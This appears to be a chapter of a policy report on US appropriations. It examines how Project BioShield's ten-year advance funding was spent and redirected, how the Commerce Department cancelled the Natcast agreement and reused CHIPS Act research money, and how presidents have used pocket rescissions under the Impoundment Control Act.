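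### A guaranteed market for medicines

Project BioShield used advance funding to persuade companies to develop medicines that might never be used. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the government wanted vaccines and treatments for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks. Drug companies pointed out that the government might be the only large buyer, and they could not know years ahead whether it would buy the products or what it would pay.

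In the Homeland Security spending act for fiscal year 2004, signed in October 2003, Congress provided $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases. It then set the detailed rules in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* describes both steps.

1. The Department of Homeland Security determines that an agent, such as anthrax, is a threat to national security.
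2. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) signs a contract with a company for a product that may still be years from completion. The original limit was eight years before delivery, which Congress later raised to ten.
3. The contract fixes the number of doses and the price, so the company knows the least it will earn if the product succeeds.
4. HHS may pay up to half the contract's value as the company reaches agreed development milestones. The rest depends on delivery.

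Doubts about future funding can stop a company from developing a treatment. Suppose development costs $200 million and has an even chance of success, and the government offers to buy $600 million worth of the treatment if it works. The expected income is $300 million, so the project looks worthwhile, ignoring manufacturing costs and the long wait. If investors think there is only an even chance that the government will still have the money, the expected income falls to $150 million, less than the development cost, and the company does not start.

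A signed contract largely removed that doubt, because it committed the money. The reserve mattered more to companies whose products were not yet ready for a contract, because they had to invest first and hope that enough money would remain.

HHS could commit no more than $3.4 billion of the reserve through fiscal year 2008, according to an archived department page, *Project BioShield Funding*. That left about $2.2 billion for the second half of the decade. Congress later used a somewhat similar approach in the CHIPS Act, which released money in yearly installments.

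### The failed anthrax vaccine

HHS signed its first BioShield contract in November 2004, agreeing to pay VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, due within three years. VaxGen missed a development milestone, and HHS ended the contract in December 2006 without receiving a dose.

The failure cost the reserve only about $2 million, for security improvements that HHS had required at VaxGen's facility. The lost time mattered more, because HHS had tied up 16 percent of the ten-year reserve, or about a quarter of what it could commit by 2008, in one unfinished product for two years.

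The long period of availability limited the damage. HHS could put the remaining $877 million back into the reserve and use it for other medicines. If the contract had used a one-year appropriation for fiscal year 2005, that money would have expired more than a year before the contract ended.

Starting in 2005, HHS also bought an older, licensed anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions, so the country was not relying on VaxGen alone. HHS paid $700 million for almost 29 million doses, or about $24 a dose, roughly twice the price in the VaxGen contract.

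A guaranteed buyer helps a company only if the company can finish developing its product. In 2006, Congress responded to problems with the BioShield purchasing program by creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in HHS. BARDA runs the BioShield contracts and also pays companies directly to develop products that are not ready for a BioShield contract.

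### Where the $5.6 billion went

By the end of the advance appropriation in fiscal year 2013, HHS had committed about $3.3 billion to purchases.

| Threat | What HHS bought | Cost, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Licensed vaccine and two treatments | 1,454 |
| Smallpox | 24 million vaccine doses and 1.7 million doses of an antiviral | 1,085 |
| Botulinum toxin | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | 476 |
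| Radiation | Four treatments, including potassium iodide for children | 234 |
| Nerve agents | A drug to stop seizures | 58 |
| Anthrax, VaxGen contract | Nothing delivered | 2 |
| Total | | 3,309 |

The smallpox vaccine was for people whose medical conditions ruled out the one already in the stockpile. HHS could buy products before the Food and Drug Administration had approved them, and two of these, an anthrax treatment and the botulinum antitoxin, later won approval. The reserve therefore did help create new medicines. But about 90 percent of the spending went to anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin, and HHS used none of the reserve to buy products against several other listed threats, including Ebola and plague.

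Congress took most of the remaining money for other purposes.

| Use of the reserve | $ millions | Share of the appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 3,309 | 59% |
| Product development through BARDA | 1,825 | 33% |
| Basic research on biodefense and emerging diseases | 304 | 5% |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 | 2% |
| Rescinded | 25 | Less than 1% |

These sums total $5.6 billion, $7 million more than Congress appropriated. The Congressional Research Service does not explain the difference, which is too small to matter here. Congress removed $2.291 billion, or 41 percent of the reserve, but it canceled only $25 million of that outright and redirected the other $2.266 billion.

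All the transfers came between 2009 and 2013, starting in the first year that HHS could have gone beyond the $3.4 billion limit. Over the decade, HHS committed an average of about $330 million a year, compared with the $560 million that Congress had planned for, which left a large balance to transfer.

Whether this harmed the program depends on its purpose. About 97 percent of the money stayed in biodefense, counting the basic research, and the development work addressed a real gap, because HHS could not buy medicines that no company had brought close to completion. But the guaranteed market shrank from $5.6 billion to $3.3 billion, and companies that had planned around the larger sum had no right to the difference.

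The transfers also meant that appropriators did not have to find money for BARDA's work in this area elsewhere in the budget. They first funded it directly in fiscal year 2014, after the reserve had run out. As with brain research under the Cures Act, money that Congress had set aside for several years replaced regular appropriations.

### Annual money after 2013

In 2013 Congress authorized another $2.8 billion for BioShield purchases over five years, the same average of $560 million a year as before, but this time it did not appropriate the money in advance. For fiscal year 2014 it provided $255 million, less than half the authorized average, though the money had no expiry date. It provided another $415 million for BARDA's development work.

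Congress also let the health secretary move up to $1.4 billion of the five-year authorization from purchases to development. Each earlier transfer had needed a provision in a spending law, but now the secretary only had to notify Congress first. This made the program more flexible but weakened the market guarantee.

Companies objected to the return to yearly votes. They said a multi-year reserve helped managers justify investing in these products over others and made it easier to raise money from outside investors. But the Congressional Research Service noted that the Defense Department and NASA manage complex purchases over many years with annual appropriations.

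BioShield's needs were uneven because several medicines might be ready for contracts in one year and none in the next. No-year money helps because HHS can save unused funds for a busier year, but companies still can't know how much Congress will add later. The Congressional Research Service suggested a shorter advance appropriation as a compromise, since a longer one gives future Congresses more opportunity to transfer the money.

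A ten-year sum also could not pay for a permanent stockpile, because medicines and vaccines expire. HHS had already used part of the reserve to replace old anthrax and smallpox products, and each successful purchase added to later replacement costs. For some products, HHS reduced those costs by having the manufacturer store the doses and rotate them through its commercial stock.

It was also hard to use results to argue for renewing the money. If no attack occurs, the stockpile may have been either unnecessary or sensible insurance. The Congressional Research Service warned that lawmakers might take the absence of attacks since 2001 as a reason to end the funding.

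### Delay and hostile majorities

Late budgets often interrupt programs that most members of Congress want to keep. In 2019, the staff of tribal clinics went unpaid because Congress and the president could not agree on a spending law, not because a majority had voted to leave them unpaid. An advance appropriation prevents such interruptions.

Because public broadcasting's funding had been appropriated in advance, its opponents had to win a vote to cancel it, and they only narrowly succeeded. If one member had switched sides in the House's first vote on the bill, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed.

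But the advance may also have made the corporation easier to close. With annual funding, opponents would have had to keep the corporation's money out of the next spending law, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. The stopgap that ended the 2025 shutdown might well have continued that funding. With the advance, one bill that needed only a simple majority could cancel two future years of uncommitted funding. Annual funding would not have been safe either, since the president could have requested a rescission after each new appropriation.

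The IHS had the political support that public broadcasting lacked. Its advance appropriations protected patients from a shutdown, but allies in Congress kept that funding arrangement in place. When the administration proposed ending it, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee publicly refused.

Appropriating money one year ahead is enough to cover most delays. Shutdowns have lasted weeks, and even a stopgap that runs for the whole fiscal year ends before a one-year advance does. Appropriating it ten years ahead mainly adds protection against later Congresses that would have voted for less money. It may also encourage companies or laboratories to make long investments, as it was meant to do in BioShield. But the money for those extra years stays uncommitted longest, so it is the easiest for a hostile majority to cancel or a friendly one to spend on something else.

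## What happened to the CHIPS Act research money?

Congress passed laws to move Project BioShield's money to other uses, but the executive branch changed the use of the CHIPS Act's research money without a new law. Congress left the $11 billion appropriation in place, but the Commerce Department canceled most of the first awards and began funding different companies on different terms.

### Fifty billion dollars in one law

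The United States had about 37 percent of the world's capacity to make semiconductor chips in 1990 and about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In August 2022 Congress provided the Commerce Department with $50 billion to subsidize factories and pay for research. The table shows the funding schedule in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 117–167* (2023).

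| Fiscal year | Factories | Research | Total, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19.0 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 2026 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Total | 39.0 | 11.0 | 50.0 |

Each installment became available without another appropriation and has no expiry date. Congress set time limits on some smaller sums in the same law. The Defense Department receives $400 million a year through fiscal year 2027, and each installment expires after one year. The State Department receives $100 million a year and has five years to commit each installment.

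The bill was formally an appropriations act for the legislative branch, so the money would normally have counted as discretionary. Congress told scorekeepers not to count it against the Appropriations Committees' allocations, and the scorekeepers treated it as mandatory instead. But Congress also kept it off the pay-as-you-go tallies. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) put the bill's addition to deficits at $79 billion over ten years, including the cost of a tax credit for chip factories.

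The Senate Commerce Committee's limit on mandatory spending still applied. Senator Sanders's *Budget Scorekeeping Report* (2022) shows the committee $24.4 billion over that limit for 2022, almost entirely because of the CHIPS Act.

Congress did not designate the CHIPS Act's chip money as emergency spending, although a Senate Commerce Committee summary calls it "emergency supplemental appropriations". The law's only emergency designation covers a separate $19 million for Supreme Court security.

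Congress also exempted the chip money from sequestration. At the 5.7 percent rate applied to the Prevention Fund, automatic cuts would have taken about $1.5 billion from the last four installments.

The yearly spending bills still mattered because Congress kept the power to divide each installment differently. The president could allocate the money only after that year's full spending act for the Commerce Department had passed, so a late budget could delay even these funds. Appropriators used their power in the 2024 act to set aside $3.5 billion of the factory money for a secure supply of chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

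### The much larger sums that Congress only authorized

In the same law, Congress authorized about $200 billion over ten years, mainly for research. That was four times the amount the Commerce Department received for chips, but the authorization itself provided no money. The law authorized about $16.7 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal year 2025, and Congress appropriated $9.1 billion, a little over half.

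The chip programs did not depend on those yearly votes, and they received their full $50 billion on schedule.

### What the research money was for

Congress had described the research programs in a defense law the year before. That law required the Commerce Department to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a program for advanced packaging (ways of connecting chips to each other) and a measurement research program at NIST. It also allowed the department to create up to three manufacturing institutes.

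Of the first $5 billion, Congress reserved $2 billion for the center, $2.5 billion for packaging, and $500 million for the measurement research and the institutes together. Commerce could divide the other $6 billion among all four programs as it chose.

The center was meant to help researchers turn small laboratory experiments into products that a factory could make. Some of its planners had imec in mind, a Belgian research center that began in 1984 with only government money and by 2024 received 75 percent of its budget from industry. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a former adviser as saying that an independent operator would keep the center "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding".

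In 2023 Commerce appointed a committee to choose the trustees of a new nonprofit, later called Natcast, which would run the center. The trustees incorporated the nonprofit that October. Natcast signed up 200 companies and universities as members and planned three research facilities. The largest commitment was $825 million for a site in Albany, New York, where members could use extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest patterns on chips.

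On January 16, 2025, four days before the new president took office, Commerce and Natcast signed an agreement that made Natcast the center's operator for ten years and promised it up to $7.4 billion. Commerce had to pay in advance, every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. The agreement also left out the usual clause that lets the government cancel a contract for its own convenience.

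These terms were meant to protect a research institution in ways that a long appropriation alone does not. They lasted about seven months. Zhang's sources said the new leadership at Commerce withheld approvals from the start, which held up Natcast's research awards, investment fund and facilities.

### Why Commerce declared the agreement void

Commerce Secretary Lutnick (2025) told Natcast in a letter on August 25 that the agreement had never had legal force. He cited the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which allows an agency to "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it.

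*Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act* (Justice Department, Office of Legal Counsel, 2025) sets out the argument.

1. No law specifically authorized Natcast. Congress had told Commerce to run the center as a consortium with the private sector, but had not mentioned a corporation. Elsewhere in the 2022 law, it explicitly ordered the energy secretary to create a nonprofit corporation, so it knew how to do so.
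2. Commerce established Natcast, although private individuals signed the papers. The department chose the committee that chose the trustees, and gave the trustees a 249-page guidebook with ready-made bylaws. One trustee had worked on the plan as a political appointee at Commerce.
3. Natcast acted as an agency, because it did a job that Congress had given to Commerce and relied on federal money to do it.

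The Office of Legal Counsel had earlier told Commerce informally that the plan was lawful, but warned that the question was close. It had relied on its 2006 opinion about a foundation set up under a lumber trade settlement with Canada. A US official would choose only the group that chose the foundation's directors, and the office thought this probably did not count as establishing the foundation. In 2025 it called that reasoning wrong and withdrew its advice about Natcast.

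The first point seems the strongest, since Congress could easily have authorized a corporation and did not. The third is more open to dispute. The office acknowledged that Natcast had great autonomy, and it had seen no evidence that Commerce appointed the board or barred it from making policy. But the office treated a lack of control as a possible reason for more concern, because the 1945 act was meant to stop corporations from spending federal money without supervision. On this reading, an agency would have trouble creating an independent operator without a specific law, no matter how much control it kept. The opinion binds the executive branch but is not a court ruling.

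Lutnick also objected that the agreement was meant to bind future administrations. In a press release, the Department of Commerce criticized the agreement for lacking a cancellation clause and called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

Natcast's side of the dispute comes mainly from five former trustees and officials who spoke to Zhang anonymously. They defended Natcast's independence as a way to keep the center working on long-term problems. One former trustee thought Commerce already had too much control because it could veto any of Natcast's programs. A former official accepted that a new administration might run the center differently but said companies had spent years helping to build it and many would not do so again.

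### What the cancellations cost

Natcast laid off its staff and stopped work in September 2025. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) reported in August that the other main research awards, all from January 2025, also had problems.

| Program | Amount, $ millions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Natcast, to run the national center | 7,400 | Declared void in August 2025 |
| Institute for digital models of factories | 285 | Terminated in December 2025 |
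| Three packaging projects | 300 | One terminated in April 2026, two undecided in July |
| NIST's own measurement research | 347 spent | 64 of 65 projects continuing |

The canceled awards came to about $7.8 billion, or 71 percent of the research appropriation. By GAO's count, Commerce had spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation, almost four years after Congress provided the money. More than two-thirds of that spending went to NIST's own research, and $79.2 million went to administration. The $506.8 million appears to leave out $17.3 million that Commerce had paid to the canceled institute. Commerce was still working out the cost of closing the institute.

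Closing Natcast cost $64.1 million, for expenses such as leases. Commerce recovered most of the other money it had paid to Natcast. GAO also found that the center lost at least two years of planning because of the change. One of Zhang's sources said that almost everyone at Commerce who had overseen the center left in 2025. Another thought that carrying out Natcast's plans would take 200 to 300 people.

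One packaging company completed milestones between May 2025 and February 2026, received no payment for them and stopped work. Its award formally remained in force.

In April 2026 Commerce issued a charter under which it will run the center itself. A month later, it had not contacted the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, although the law requires all three to take part. GAO recommended that Commerce make detailed plans for the center and the packaging program, and that it restore an industry advisory committee it had let lapse. Commerce agreed, but GAO cannot force it to act.

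### Where the money is going instead

Since September 2025, Commerce has invited proposals for a wide range of work, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biotechnology. Companies may have to give the government shares, royalties or another financial return. NIST staff described this as a "venture capital-style approach".

By July 2026 Commerce had made three new awards totaling $900 million and taken equity in each company. SandboxAQ received $500 million to find new chipmaking materials with AI, I-Pulse $250 million for chips that work in harsh environments, and xLight $150 million for a new light source for lithography. Commerce had also made preliminary awards of about $2 billion for quantum computing and $874 million for the computing supply chain.

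In October it offered up to $389 million more for research on power semiconductors and their materials, as Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) reported. The largest share, up to $175 million, would go to the fusion company Helion. The government would take minority stakes in all four companies involved, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD, 4 şirketin çip ve kritik malzeme çalışmalarına 389 milyon dolar destek* (2026).

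If Commerce completes all these awards, they will use about $4.2 billion, or 38 percent of the research appropriation. Much of the work concerns chips, and some of it may be good research. Congress also wanted the national center to have an investment fund for start-ups, so investing in companies has some basis in the law. But GAO found that Commerce had not explained how its new awards fit the four programs Congress described. Grants to separate companies also do not give other researchers a shared place to work.

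A former Commerce official saw a choice between funding projects that industry could take over and building "an enduring institution for many decades". Zhang's sources expected the new leadership to prefer results before the president's term ended.

The lack of an expiry date made it easier for Commerce to reuse the money it had promised to Natcast. No-year money had likewise let the health department buy other medicines after the VaxGen contract failed. Commerce plans to accept proposals until September 30, 2029, more than eight months into the next presidential term. If much of the money is still uncommitted then, the next administration could change its use again.

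### The factory subsidies

The factory program faced a more direct threat in March 2025, when President Trump asked Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce the debt. Although his party controlled both chambers, Congress kept the program and in July raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent.

Most of the signed awards continued. By April 2026 Commerce had paid $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. Apart from Intel, whose terms changed, eleven companies had reached 24 construction or production milestones by the dates in their contracts and received payments for them. As of July, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly canceled or reduced, although 12 companies with preliminary agreements had received no final award.

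Commerce renegotiated and amended the awards of 14 companies, in some cases removing childcare requirements or changing deadlines. Lutnick told senators that federal money should cover 4 percent or less of a project's cost. Two companies, TSMC and Micron, met that target by promising to invest more of their own money, and Micron's award grew by $275 million.

Intel's amendment went much further. In November 2024 the company had won $7.865 billion for six projects, with payments tied to milestones. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9 percent stake in Intel, then worth $8.9 billion, in return for the unpaid part of that award and $3.2 billion from the military chip program. Commerce removed the remaining milestones and agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent the amount of its award on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, and it no longer has to report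 on the original milestones.

The stake was a very good investment, worth about $44.6 billion by July 15, 2026. But the government gave up its main contractual way to make sure Intel finished the factories. The amendment also makes the program's payment figures look better than they are, because Intel received 60 percent of the $13.1 billion, while the other companies had received only about 22 percent of their awards.

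Commerce broadened the factory program as well. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026 it funded nine new projects at five companies, and about 70 percent of the direct funding went to companies that process minerals or make magnets. The program's earlier materials awards were for glass, filters, purifiers and polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make chips.

The factory companies had several advantages over Natcast. They existed before the program, so the 1945 act did not threaten their awards. They were investing far more of their own money than the government was, and canceling their awards could have stopped visible construction projects. They could also offer the government shares or larger investments in a renegotiation. Natcast, a nonprofit, had no shares and almost no money except what Commerce gave it.

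### Would a different law have protected the research?

Congress could have described the research more narrowly, for example by fixing the center's share in all five years and barring Commerce from using that money for anything else. This would have left less room for the new company awards, but it would also have limited the original plan, because Congress had reserved only $2 billion for the center and Commerce needed some of the remaining money to promise Natcast $7.4 billion.

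Congress cannot make an agency spend money well or quickly by wording a law narrowly. The law already required a center operating as a consortium, but in mid-2026 the country still had no working center. Appropriators could have used their yearly power over the installments to name programs and recipients, as they have done with the Prevention Fund since 2014. But that would have brought back some of the yearly bargaining the law was meant to avoid.

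Signing the awards earlier would probably have helped only if the work had also started earlier. Commerce committed the money to Natcast before the administration changed, but Natcast had drawn only about $50 million by August 2025. The Office of Legal Counsel cited that figure as a reason to give little weight to anyone's reliance on the agreement. If the three facilities had been open, closing them would have cost more and affected many more companies. But starting fast would also have been risky, because Commerce would have had to choose sites and equipment before it knew much about what researchers needed.

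Congress could have avoided the legal objection to Natcast by creating the nonprofit itself. The Office of Legal Counsel listed several nonprofits that Congress had created, including foundations that support medical and agricultural research. Congress had also used a similar arrangement for patient-centered outcomes research.

Legal status alone would not have protected the money. The institute for digital factory models belonged to the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an established nonprofit, and Commerce ended its award because it no longer fitted the administration's priorities. Congress would also have had to require payments to the new nonprofit and limit the department's power to stop them. Even then, a later Congress could have taken the money back, as it did from the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

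The research money was safest in NIST's own laboratories. Their 65 projects include work on reference materials for chipmaking and three-dimensional imaging of features below a chip's surface, and Commerce plans to continue all 64 that are unfinished. This work closely matched one of the law's requirements and needed no outside operator. But a government laboratory could not easily have replaced the national center, which was supposed to bring together hundreds of companies and universities and eventually fund itself.

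## Can the president withhold or outwait protected money?

An administration that dislikes a program can redirect its money, as the Commerce Department did after declaring the Natcast agreement void, or leave the money unspent. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts leaving money unspent. But in 2025 and 2026, the president used the law's waiting period to withhold funds until they expired.

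### The Impoundment Control Act step by step

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act after President Nixon refused to spend some of the money it had appropriated. GAO counts both deliberate withholding and inaction by officials as impoundment.

A president who wants to cancel money sends Congress a special message, as happened with public broadcasting funds in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes how OMB then changes the apportionment so that the agency can't commit the money during the 45-day review. If Congress doesn't pass a rescission bill in that time, the executive must release the money, and the president may not propose to rescind it again.

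The 45 days leave out any period when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days to a set date. Congress now usually avoids such adjournments by holding brief formal sessions during its breaks, so almost every calendar day counts toward the 45.

A president who wants only to delay spending can propose a deferral, also by special message. The act allows deferrals to prepare for contingencies or to capture savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, and where another law specifically permits them. NIST could defer $5 million as a reserve against storm damage to a laboratory, but not because a new director disliked the research. A deferral may not run past the end of the fiscal year.

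An agency needs no special message for a programmatic delay, a pause that comes from running the program itself. NIST might receive too few good proposals, for example, or need extra months to review them. Disputes arise because a deliberate hold can look much the same from outside. GAO concluded in *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025) that the Energy Department had broken the act by delaying a program's money for policy reasons.

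### Research grants with nobody to award them

An agency can also cause its own delay. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, funds research on how to make medical care safer and more effective. Congress gave it lump sums for fiscal year 2025. HHS then announced a reorganization and dismissed the employees who administered the agency's grants. Over the following months, the agency awarded fewer grants.

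GAO's *Application of Impoundment Control Act to the Availability of Funds for Grants*, issued on October 7, 2026, ruled that HHS had impounded grant funds and that this was not a programmatic delay. HHS had broken the law because it had not sent Congress a special message. GAO agreed that a lump-sum appropriation gives an agency wide freedom to choose among research projects, but said that an agency that drops one project must spend the money on another that the appropriation allows.

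GAO ruled more than a year after fiscal year 2025 ended. A lawsuit over the delayed grants was still under way at the time. Any one-year money that the agency had failed to commit expired on September 30, 2025, and GAO cannot revive it. Longer availability would have kept the money usable but would not have replaced the staff.

NIH lost time in a similar way. HHS ordered its agencies to stop publishing notices of the meetings at which reviewers judge grant applications, and NIH published none from January 22 to March 3, 2025. GAO found that HHS had violated the act in this case too.

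### Running out the clock

In a pocket rescission, the president proposes to cancel money so late that it expires before the 45 days are over. Suppose NIST still has $60 million of one-year money on September 1, 2027. The president asks Congress that day to rescind it, and OMB withholds it. The 45 days last until October 16, but the money expires at the end of September 30. NIST can then no longer use it to sign grants, even though Congress has not voted to cancel it.

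If the president had sent the same request on July 1, the withholding would have ended on August 15, leaving NIST about six weeks to award grants. A pocket rescission of money that expires on September 30 therefore becomes possible in mid-August.

GAO and OMB disagree about whether this is legal. In a second paper with the same main title, the Congressional Research Service traces the dispute to the act's provision that money proposed for rescission "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it within 45 days. GAO reads this to mean that the executive must release the money unless Congress votes to cancel it, with no other exception. Because an agency can't use expired money, GAO concludes that the executive must release it early enough for the agency to spend it sensibly.

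OMB replies that the act allows 45 days of withholding and sets no earlier deadline for money about to expire. It also notes that Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year but wrote no such limit for rescissions. That is a fair point about the text, but under OMB's reading the president can ask Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires even if Congress refuses.

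The constitutionality of pocket rescissions is also disputed. GAO compares them to the Line Item Veto Act of 1996, which the Supreme Court struck down because it let the president undo parts of laws without new legislation. The administration answers that the president repeals nothing, because the money lapses under the laws Congress wrote. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* also defends the practice as constitutional.

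Defenders of pocket rescissions cite precedents from the 1970s. Hal Duncan, nominated for OMB's second-highest post, told senators in June 2026 that the Ford administration had used them, and he would not promise to forgo them (Scholtes (2026), in *OMB nominee ‘can’t commit’ to forgoing ‘pocket rescissions’*). The Congressional Research Service found two fairly clear cases and a possible third among more than 1,300 proposed rescissions. In 1975, $10 million for the Community Services Administration lapsed while President Ford was withholding it, and in 1977, $21 million for foreign military credit lapsed under President Carter.

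Ford's and Carter's requests are weak precedents for a request made in the last days of September. Ford sent his 67 days before the money expired, and Carter sent his 73 days before. The period for Congress to act ran past the expiry date because Congress adjourned for most or all of August. Congress also later approved Carter's cancellation by law.

### Foreign aid in August 2025

On August 28, 2025, President Trump proposed to rescind $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on September 30. The Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025) lists $3.2 billion of that as international development funding and $900 million as contributions to the United Nations. The Senate didn't receive the proposal until September 8, so the 45-day period ran to October 23, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Pocket Rescissions and the Power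 of the Purse*.

Nonprofit groups that received foreign aid grants had been suing over withheld funds since February. In March a federal trial court in Washington ordered the government to make the money available. An appeals court lifted part of that order on August 28, and the president sent his message to Congress within hours.

On September 3, the trial court issued a new order requiring the government to commit all the foreign aid money due to expire that month, about $10 billion including the sums in the president's request. The judge went further than GAO does, appearing to conclude that the president can't withhold money at all while Congress considers a request, although presidents of both parties had done so. The appeals court refused to suspend the order, but Chief Justice John Roberts paused the part that covered the president's request.

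On September 26 the full Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding more than $4 billion, which expired four days later. In a brief order quoted in Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the justices wrote that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the 1974 act ruled out the lawsuit. They also thought the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the groups.

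The Court added that its order "should not be read as a final determination on the merits", so it left open whether pocket rescissions are legal. The groups still lost access to the money. The foreign affairs reasoning might not apply to research at NIST or NIH, but the doubt about who may sue would apply there too.

### Eleven accounts in September 2026

The president tried again on September 25, 2026, this time with five days left in the fiscal year. His message covered about $810 million in 11 accounts. About $567 million was for refugee resettlement programs, and the rest included money for health, education and housing.

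Four days later, GAO repeated its objection in decision B-338788, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*: "The President may not force the expiration of budget authority Congress has already enacted." GAO took no position on the programs themselves.

White House budget director Russell Vought replied on X that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and judged cases according to which party held the White House. White House officials say GAO's opinions don't bind them because GAO is part of the legislative branch, Roll Call reported.

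Three groups of plaintiffs sued within days, according to Macagnone (2026), in *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback*.

| Plaintiffs | Court | What they challenge | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Urban League and other housing groups | Washington, D.C. | $56 million for housing counseling | Judge suspended the expiry date |
| Association of education grant recipients | Washington, D.C. | $24.9 million for students from migrant families | Filed September 30 |
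| California, Maine, Maryland and other states | Northern California | The president's claimed power to cancel money alone | Filed September 30 |

In the housing case, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expiry date late on September 30, just before the money would have lapsed. *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds* (Hood-Nuño, 2026) reported that she had not decided whether the groups should win broader relief. *Judge temporarily blocks Trump’s efforts to cut $56M in housing funding* (Miller) reported the government's argument that a court can't override a deadline set by Congress. Cobb's order covered about 7 percent of the money in the president's request. It kept the housing money available but did not require the government to award it.

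The amount still uncommitted suggests that the problem began well before the president's message. The National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) puts the canceled housing money at $56.1 million of a $57.5 million appropriation, so almost 98 percent was still uncommitted with five days left. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the cancellations, argues in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* that the administration had been illegally withholding the money in the 11 accounts for months. An agency that signs most of its grants by midsummer would leave much less to cancel, provided OMB had released the money by then.

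### Who may sue

The 1974 act lets the Comptroller General sue to make the executive release money. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held that grant recipients could not enforce the act themselves, because Congress had given that role to the Comptroller General. The court did not decide whether they could sue under the separate law that appropriated the money.

The administration told the Supreme Court that Congress had designed a "complex scheme of interbranch dialogue" for these disputes. On this view, the president makes a request, Congress answers, and GAO can sue if the president breaks the rules. The administration argued that lawsuits by thousands of grant recipients would interrupt that process.

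The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities responds by citing the act's provision that it does not affect the "claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". The center also doubts that the president and Congress can have a dialogue when the president sends a request five days before the money expires and the House has already left Washington. The administration has argued that it would not have to release the money even if Congress voted against a pocket rescission.

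GAO would struggle to act in time because the Comptroller General must generally wait 25 days before suing. A wait that began in September 2026 would have lasted well into October. If nobody else may sue, a president can send a request too late for any court to stop it before the money expires.

The housing groups also allege that the administration canceled their money to punish them for their views, in violation of the First Amendment. A White House news release had called one of them a "radical left NGO". This claim doesn't depend on the 1974 act, so the groups might be able to pursue it even if the Supreme Court limits suits under that act. A laboratory that lost money to a general budget cut would have no such claim.

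### Expiring money and no-year money

A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. The president can propose to cancel no-year money and withhold it for 45 days. If Congress doesn't agree, the executive must release the money, and the agency can still use all of it.

The act also protects money that another law requires an agency to pay out. Formula grants are the main example, because Congress has already decided how much each state receives. The president may ask Congress to cancel them but may not withhold them in the meantime. GAO extends this protection to projects that members of Congress have named in law, and to any program in which the agency has no discretion over committing the money. Competitive research grants usually don't qualify, because the agency chooses who receives them.

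| Money | Pocket rescission | Delay without a request to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| One-year, uncommitted | Possible every year from mid-August | Money lapses on September 30 |
| Five-year, uncommitted | Possible near the end of the fifth year | Money lapses after the fifth year |
| No-year, uncommitted | Not possible | Money stays available, but no date forces its use |
| Formula grants | Not possible | Breaks the law that requires payment |
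| Committed in a signed grant | Not possible while the grant stands | Agency may stop payments or end the grant |

Over a decade, a president has ten opportunities for a pocket rescission with one-year appropriations, two with five-year appropriations, and none with a single no-year appropriation.

However, no-year money is easier to delay quietly. GAO holds that agencies must commit appropriations prudently "during their period of availability", and for no-year money that period has no end. An agency can keep reporting that it is reviewing its plans, and the delay may never clearly become a refusal. Judge Cobb acted on the night of September 30 because the housing groups were about to lose their money permanently. Plaintiffs waiting for no-year money would find it harder to show that they needed an immediate ruling.

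The ban on proposing the same rescission twice doesn't help if the president never proposes one. Deferrals must end with the fiscal year, but that limit doesn't stop the president from deferring the money again the next year for a permitted reason.

An inactive no-year account can also close. Section 1555 of title 31 of the U.S. Code requires the account to be closed and its balance canceled if the government has made no payments from it for two consecutive fiscal years and the agency's head or the president has determined that the agency has carried out the appropriation's purposes. If NIST made its last payment in fiscal year 2027, its account could close in October 2029 at the earliest.

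Withholding money can meet the first condition for closing the account, that no payments are made, but not the second, a finding that the program has achieved its purposes. A president would have trouble defending that finding for a testing program that NIST had barely started, but the officials who make it could be the same ones who withheld the money. Payments on even one existing grant would keep the account open, so there is a practical reason to sign some grants early.

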